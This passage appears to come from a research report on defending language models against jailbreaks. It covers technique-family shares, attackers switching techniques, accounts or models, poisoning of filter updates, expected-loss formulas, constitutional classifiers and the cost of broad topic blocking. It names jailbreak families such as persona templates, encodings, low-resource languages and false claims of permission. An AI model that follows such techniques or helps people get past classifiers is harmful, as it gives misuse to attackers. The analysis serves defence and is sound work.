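Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to defeat the updated classifier. They warn that an attacker who knew how the updates worked might design attacks around them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates one such attack, which corrupts the examples used for the update so that the new filter misses jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues also point out that a fast response is of limited use if a single answer can cause great harm, because the provider learns about the technique only after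 somebody has used it.

Filters take longer to learn to block some families than others. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter learned to stop template attacks such as the persona prompt AIM after two updates, but attacks in Base64 or Zulu were much harder for it to learn. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system the Chinese security company Sangfor uses on live traffic closed 14 of 15 newly discovered gaps between April and June 2026. The remaining gap was an attack in a language with little training data, and it stayed open because the models that generate examples produced poor ones in that language.

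Closing a gap in the filter took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Some gaps were subjects the filter had not been trained on, and others were jailbreak techniques. The table shows the filter's F1 scores on three of the techniques after successive updates. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower the score, and a perfect filter would score 100.

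| Stage | Classical Chinese | Role play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 72.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| After the update for classical Chinese | 96.7 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| After the update for role play | 96.4 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| After the update for mathematical notation | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

(Three updates for new harmful subjects came between those for classical Chinese and role play.)

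The filter retained what it had learned, but learning one technique gave it limited protection against another. An attacker blocked from using classical Chinese could have switched to mathematical notation, which the filter might have been no better at blocking than before. Ming and colleagues don't report whether anyone did this.

### Switching techniques, accounts and models

Attackers in the second phase of the LLMail-Inject contest may have shifted towards social engineering partly because their earlier techniques were blocked. The evidence that criminals switch techniques in this way consists of individual cases. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, some Russian-language users asked ChatGPT for malware code step by step after it had blocked their direct requests.

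OpenAI (2025) describes what is probably the same group and believes one operator managed several of the group's accounts. This would be evidence of displacement only if the operator opened some of those accounts after losing others.

Switching models can change an attack's success rate much more than changing a few words of the prompt. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of 15 models from five companies. Attacks limited to one prompt succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 7.9% to 88.3%, and the models ranked in a different order. An attacker might therefore have to try several models to find the one most vulnerable to a particular method.

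A Chinese influence operation seems to have gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. After the refusal, the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had been launched anyway. The wider programme ran Chinese models on its own computers, but OpenAI doesn't establish that one of them planned this campaign, and people could have planned it without AI. Displacement is clearer in the Talos logs, where the attacker switched to an uncensored model after repeated refusals.

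Attackers sometimes use several models for reasons other than being blocked. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that state-linked groups typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with other models. One group, for example, used ChatGPT to develop phishing software that it wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. These groups may have picked a different tool for each job. Still, a group that already uses two models can easily move a refused request from one to the other.

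### What each response costs

The costs below are rough estimates, except for the number of rewrites, which comes from the tests on GPT-3.5.

| Response | Cost to the attacker | Evidence that attackers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same prompt again | Seconds | Measured, but only for story requests |
| Reword the template | Usually fewer than ten automatic rewrites | Researchers measured how well it works, not how often users do it |
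| Switch techniques | Little if someone has posted a working one; otherwise hours or more of testing | A measured shift in one contest, and single cases among criminals |
| Open another account | Registration, and perhaps hiding the link to the old account | Single cases of multiple accounts, not clearly in response to a ban |
| Switch models | A subscription or suitable hardware, and possibly worse answers | Single cases |
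| Give up | Losing the model's help | No direct measurement |

Most people would presumably try the easiest options first. A casual user who wants a forbidden story may resend the prompt once or twice and then lose interest, whereas a criminal group that already pays for several models has little reason to reword a blocked prompt. A filter could therefore stop many casual attempts while only sending more serious attackers to other models.

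Giving up is the hardest response to observe, because a provider sees only that an account has become inactive. The user may have lost interest, opened another account or moved to a competitor. Even an attacker that abandons one model, as Zhipu did with Fable, may not have given up its goal. To tell these outcomes apart, providers would have to compare records of the same attackers before and after a block. They sometimes do this for individual cases. For example, OpenAI confirmed to Axios that one group it had banned was also in an Anthropic threat report.

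## How a skewed distribution should guide defence effort

Every new filter takes staff time and blocks some harmless requests, so a provider has to choose which attacks to deal with first. The obvious choice is to start with the most common technique families. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A few families account for most attempts.
2. These families stay common long enough to justify building defences against them.
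3. Common families cause more harm than rare ones.
4. People give up when a defence blocks their usual technique.

A simple formula shows how much depends on each premise. Suppose a provider receives *N* attempts and assigns each to one family. If *p* is a family's share of attempts, *s* its success rate and *h* the average harm of a success, the expected loss is:

*L* = *N* × (*p*₁*s*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃*h*₃ + …)

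In a hypothetical case, three technique families make up 70%, 25% and 5% of jailbreak attempts. Attempts in each family succeed 10% of the time, and every success does the same harm. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed. If a new defence cuts the success rate of the most common family to 1%, that family's successes fall from 70 to 7. Total successes fall from 100 to 37, so total harm falls by 63%.

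An equally good defence against the rarest family would have prevented only 4.5 successes on average. Defending against the common family prevents 14 times as many, so it is the better choice unless its downsides, including the effort it takes and the harmless requests it blocks, are more than 14 times as large.

### How uneven and how stable the shares are

The jailbreak data are less concentrated than this example, in which one family has 70% of the attempts. In the Sapienza study, the two largest of seven families together had 57% of the labels. The ranking also depends on who is attacking. The students favoured role play and fiction, contestants facing a text filter often used obfuscation, and the criminals in the Talos logs mostly claimed to have permission. A provider that based its priorities on a published study could easily prepare for the wrong family.

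Ordinary computer security has a longer record of counting techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* covers 1.6 million sightings of hacking techniques by security companies and other contributors between August 2021 and September 2023. The 15 most common of the 173 techniques observed accounted for 82% of the sightings, down from 90% for the top 15 in the previous edition.

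The techniques on the list changed much more than the degree of concentration. Seven of the earlier top 15 had dropped out, including the one ranked first. The shares have kept changing since then. Encrypting a victim's data, the central step in ransomware, ranked eleventh in the 2021–2023 data. According to Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026), the security company Picus Labs analysed 15.5 million actions from 2025 and found a 38% decline in that technique.

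Some of this movement may not reflect changes in what attackers do. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that its data include only detected events, so a technique can rise in the ranking because defenders got better at spotting it. The second edition also drew on a larger dataset. Even so, a defender would be unwise to assume that today's top techniques will remain at the top in two years.

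Rahman and Williams (2022), in *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, counted attackers instead of events. Of 599 criminal groups and malicious programs, 62% used the most common technique, running commands or scripts on the victim's computer. Of the 172 techniques in the data, 104 were each used by fewer than 5% of attackers. Rahman and Williams argue that mitigating only ten techniques could give an organization reasonable protection against a third of these attackers.

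That advice can be hard to follow because the ATT&CK catalogue listed no mitigation for five of the ten techniques. The common techniques abuse ordinary system functions, so they are hard to tell from legitimate activity. Similarly, a chatbot has difficulty telling a false claim of permission from a true one.

Another weakness of the comparison is that a jailbreaker may need only one technique to work, and can try them one at a time. The attackers in this study, by contrast, used an average of 13.6 techniques each, and a defender may stop an intrusion by blocking one necessary step. Computer security is therefore good evidence that attackers can concentrate on a few techniques, but weaker evidence that blocking those techniques would stop jailbreakers.

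### Rare techniques can do the most harm

The 63% reduction depends on the assumption that every success is equally harmful. Suppose instead that a success in the rarest family does 100 times as much harm as one in the others, perhaps because only experts use it and they want help with weapons. The 1,000 attempts then cause 70 + 25 + 500 = 595 units of harm before the new defence and 532 after it. The defence still prevents 63 successes, but it reduces harm by only 11%.

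Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also separates harm from frequency. Jailbreaks are rated on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to obtain. Frequency of use is not a criterion, although ease of obtaining a jailbreak affects how many people can use it. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is rated 0, however many people use it.

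The same technique can also become less harmful over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would get a 0 today, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. It would have received a higher rating in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw then. A provider therefore has to update its estimates of harm as well as its counts of attempts.

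The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows that a rare technique can have serious consequences even if it does little direct harm. The US government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so the evidence about the government's motive comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter did not detail its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials thought they had learned of a jailbreak. It later confirmed that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report.

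Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research thought it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

If these accounts are right, the technique's term in the formula would have been close to zero, yet the technique led Anthropic to withdraw a product that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A provider that cares about such consequences has to add them to *h*.

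### When blocked attackers try again

The 63% reduction also assumes that nobody makes a second attempt. Suppose instead that, both before and after the new defence, everyone who fails with the most common family tries the second family once.

| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that succeed | 100 | 37 |
| People who fail with the most common family | 630 | 693 |
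| Second attempts that succeed | 63 | 69.3 |
| Total successes | 163 | 106.3 |

With retries, the defence cuts the loss by 35% instead of 63%. Most of the difference comes from the larger starting total, because the defence still prevents about 57 successes, compared with 63 when nobody retries. The defence is therefore useful even with retries, but nearly three times as many successes remain.

The result is worse if the defence prompts people to try something else. Suppose nobody used to retry, but now everyone who fails with the common family does, because they realise from a conspicuous warning that the provider has caught on. Successes would rise from 100 to about 106. The evidence on displacement comes mostly from single cases, so a provider can't assume that either scenario describes its own users.

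Some attackers try far more than twice. If someone makes *n* attempts with each of the three families, and every attempt has an independent chance of working, the probability of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − [(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)]ⁿ

The table compares 1,000 casual users who each try once with one persistent attacker who makes ten attempts with each family.

| Defence | Successes among 1,000 casual users | Chance that the persistent attacker succeeds |
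|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96% |
| Cut the most common family from 10% to 1% | 37 | 89% |
| Cut every family from 10% to 5% | 50 | 79% |
| Cut every family from 10% to 0.1% | 1 | 3% |

Concentrating on the common family works better against casual users than halving the success rate everywhere, but it works less well against a persistent attacker. Even if the provider completely blocked the two largest families, an attacker who made 30 attempts with the rarest one would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker is willing to try everything, their success depends on the weakest defence, even if few people normally attack it. An attacker who already knows which family works best doesn't need to try the others.

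Real attempts are not independent, since a prompt that has failed nine times will probably fail a tenth. The provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it bans an account after five failures, an attacker with a 10% chance each time has a 41% chance of succeeding before the ban. Attackers can open new accounts, but a ban makes each further set of attempts harder, whatever technique they use.

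### Dividing the effort

These calculations suggest treating two kinds of misuse separately. In casual misuse, many people make a few attempts each, and each success does limited harm. The number of successes matters most here, and a provider can reduce it with little effort by covering the common techniques. The provider can leave some rare techniques uncovered, but a filter that annoys many honest users would do more harm than good.

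Few people attempt catastrophic misuse, such as seeking help with a biological weapon, but they may be persistent and well funded. One success could outweigh everything else in the formula. Covering the common techniques does little to stop these attackers, so the provider needs a defence that works whatever technique they choose. The provider may also accept more false refusals here than for casual misuse.

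Criminals such as the fraud operators in the Talos logs fall between the two. They are persistent, but each success usually does limited damage. Their favourite technique, falsely claiming permission, is also hard to block.

### Cheap coverage of common techniques

One inexpensive way to cover known techniques is to describe them to a general-purpose model and ask it to look for them. *Guarding the Guardrails* tested this on 91 dialogues in which a student had jailbroken the Minerva model. The Sapienza researchers gave GPT-5 the student's messages and asked whether the student was attempting a jailbreak, once with a plain instruction and once with their taxonomy of seven families added to the prompt.

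| Result | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

Naming the families raised the detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the dialogues are independent. Several may come from the same student, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Among the tasks, the improvement was largest for attempts to make the model state falsehoods, at 29.4 percentage points, and minimal for instructions that could cause non-physical harm.

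A more serious limitation is that all 91 dialogues were successful attacks, so the test could not measure false alarms. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognize attacks, or the long list of tricks may simply have made it more likely to flag any conversation.

A second experiment gives some reason to suspect the latter. GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were about to succeed in each dialogue. It identified an average of 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and only 26% with it. The taxonomy had made GPT-5 noticeably better at detecting that something was wrong but barely helped it identify the technique. Before using such a prompt on real traffic, a provider would need to run the same comparison on harmless role play, fiction and security questions.

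Providers that train their own filters can use Peng and colleagues' method, which uses imitations of an observed attack. The method suits common techniques well because the provider will see examples of them early.

### Classifiers that judge the content

The alternative is to train a classifier on what a model must not reveal instead of on how people ask for it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on these.

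These classifiers still depend partly on technique, because the researchers varied the training examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. But the answer to a forbidden question contains much the same information whether the attacker used a persona or a false claim of authority. A classifier that recognizes this information can therefore block an attack that uses a technique missing from its training data, unless the attacker also disguises the reply.

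Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project requires many answers. If a weapon-maker needs answers to 20 questions and a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working on each, the chance of getting all 20 on the first try is only 12%. A novice also can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only sometimes or produces vague replies is much less useful than one that works every time.

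The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Some people obtained part of the harmful information.

This version refused far too many harmless requests for general use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. These results come from automated tests, so the 3,000 hours of human testing are not evidence that the later version was equally robust.

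Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced the compute the approach needs. The first stage of their production cascade is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activations. It adds almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

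The next table compares this system with three earlier ones. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
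| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the oldest system in the table added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as in the test by Sharma and colleagues, the production version would add less than 1%. The researchers measured the production version's 0.05% refusal rate by recording what it would have blocked during a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate is an upper limit on false refusals, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful.

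The evidence that the newest system is more robust is weaker. Its 198,000 attempts produced only one serious jailbreak, but that could be luck, since we would expect three or four at the oldest system's rate and fewer than two at the two-stage system's rate. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in 1,736 hours of testing the production version. Well-resourced attackers can still get past deployed classifiers of this kind, as Zhu and colleagues showed.

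Classifiers that judge content now have fewer drawbacks and also stop many common attacks, which weakens the case for working through techniques one by one. But a refusal rate of 0.05% still means up to 500 refusals per million exchanges. If one of those million exchanges came from a serious weapons project, most people would probably accept the refusals to stop it, but few would accept them to stop one forbidden story. These classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adding a similar classifier for every other forbidden subject would increase the total number of refusals.

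### What broad blocking costs

The simplest defence that doesn't depend on the jailbreak technique is to block a whole subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and a less capable model answered those the classifier detected (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

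The block affected people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or study for a biology course. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with new rules that permit more harmless uses. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that much of the original blocking was avoidable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

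Broad blocking also provides a margin for error. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that has a small effect on a classifier may unlock only these borderline requests. With a wider margin, a jailbreak needs a larger effect to become dangerous, but honest users have more of their harmless requests blocked, even when nobody is attacking.

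Security professionals also have legitimate requests blocked, because a classifier can't check whether a claim of permission is true. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block everyone from activities such as writing exploits until the company has better ways of limiting them to trusted users.
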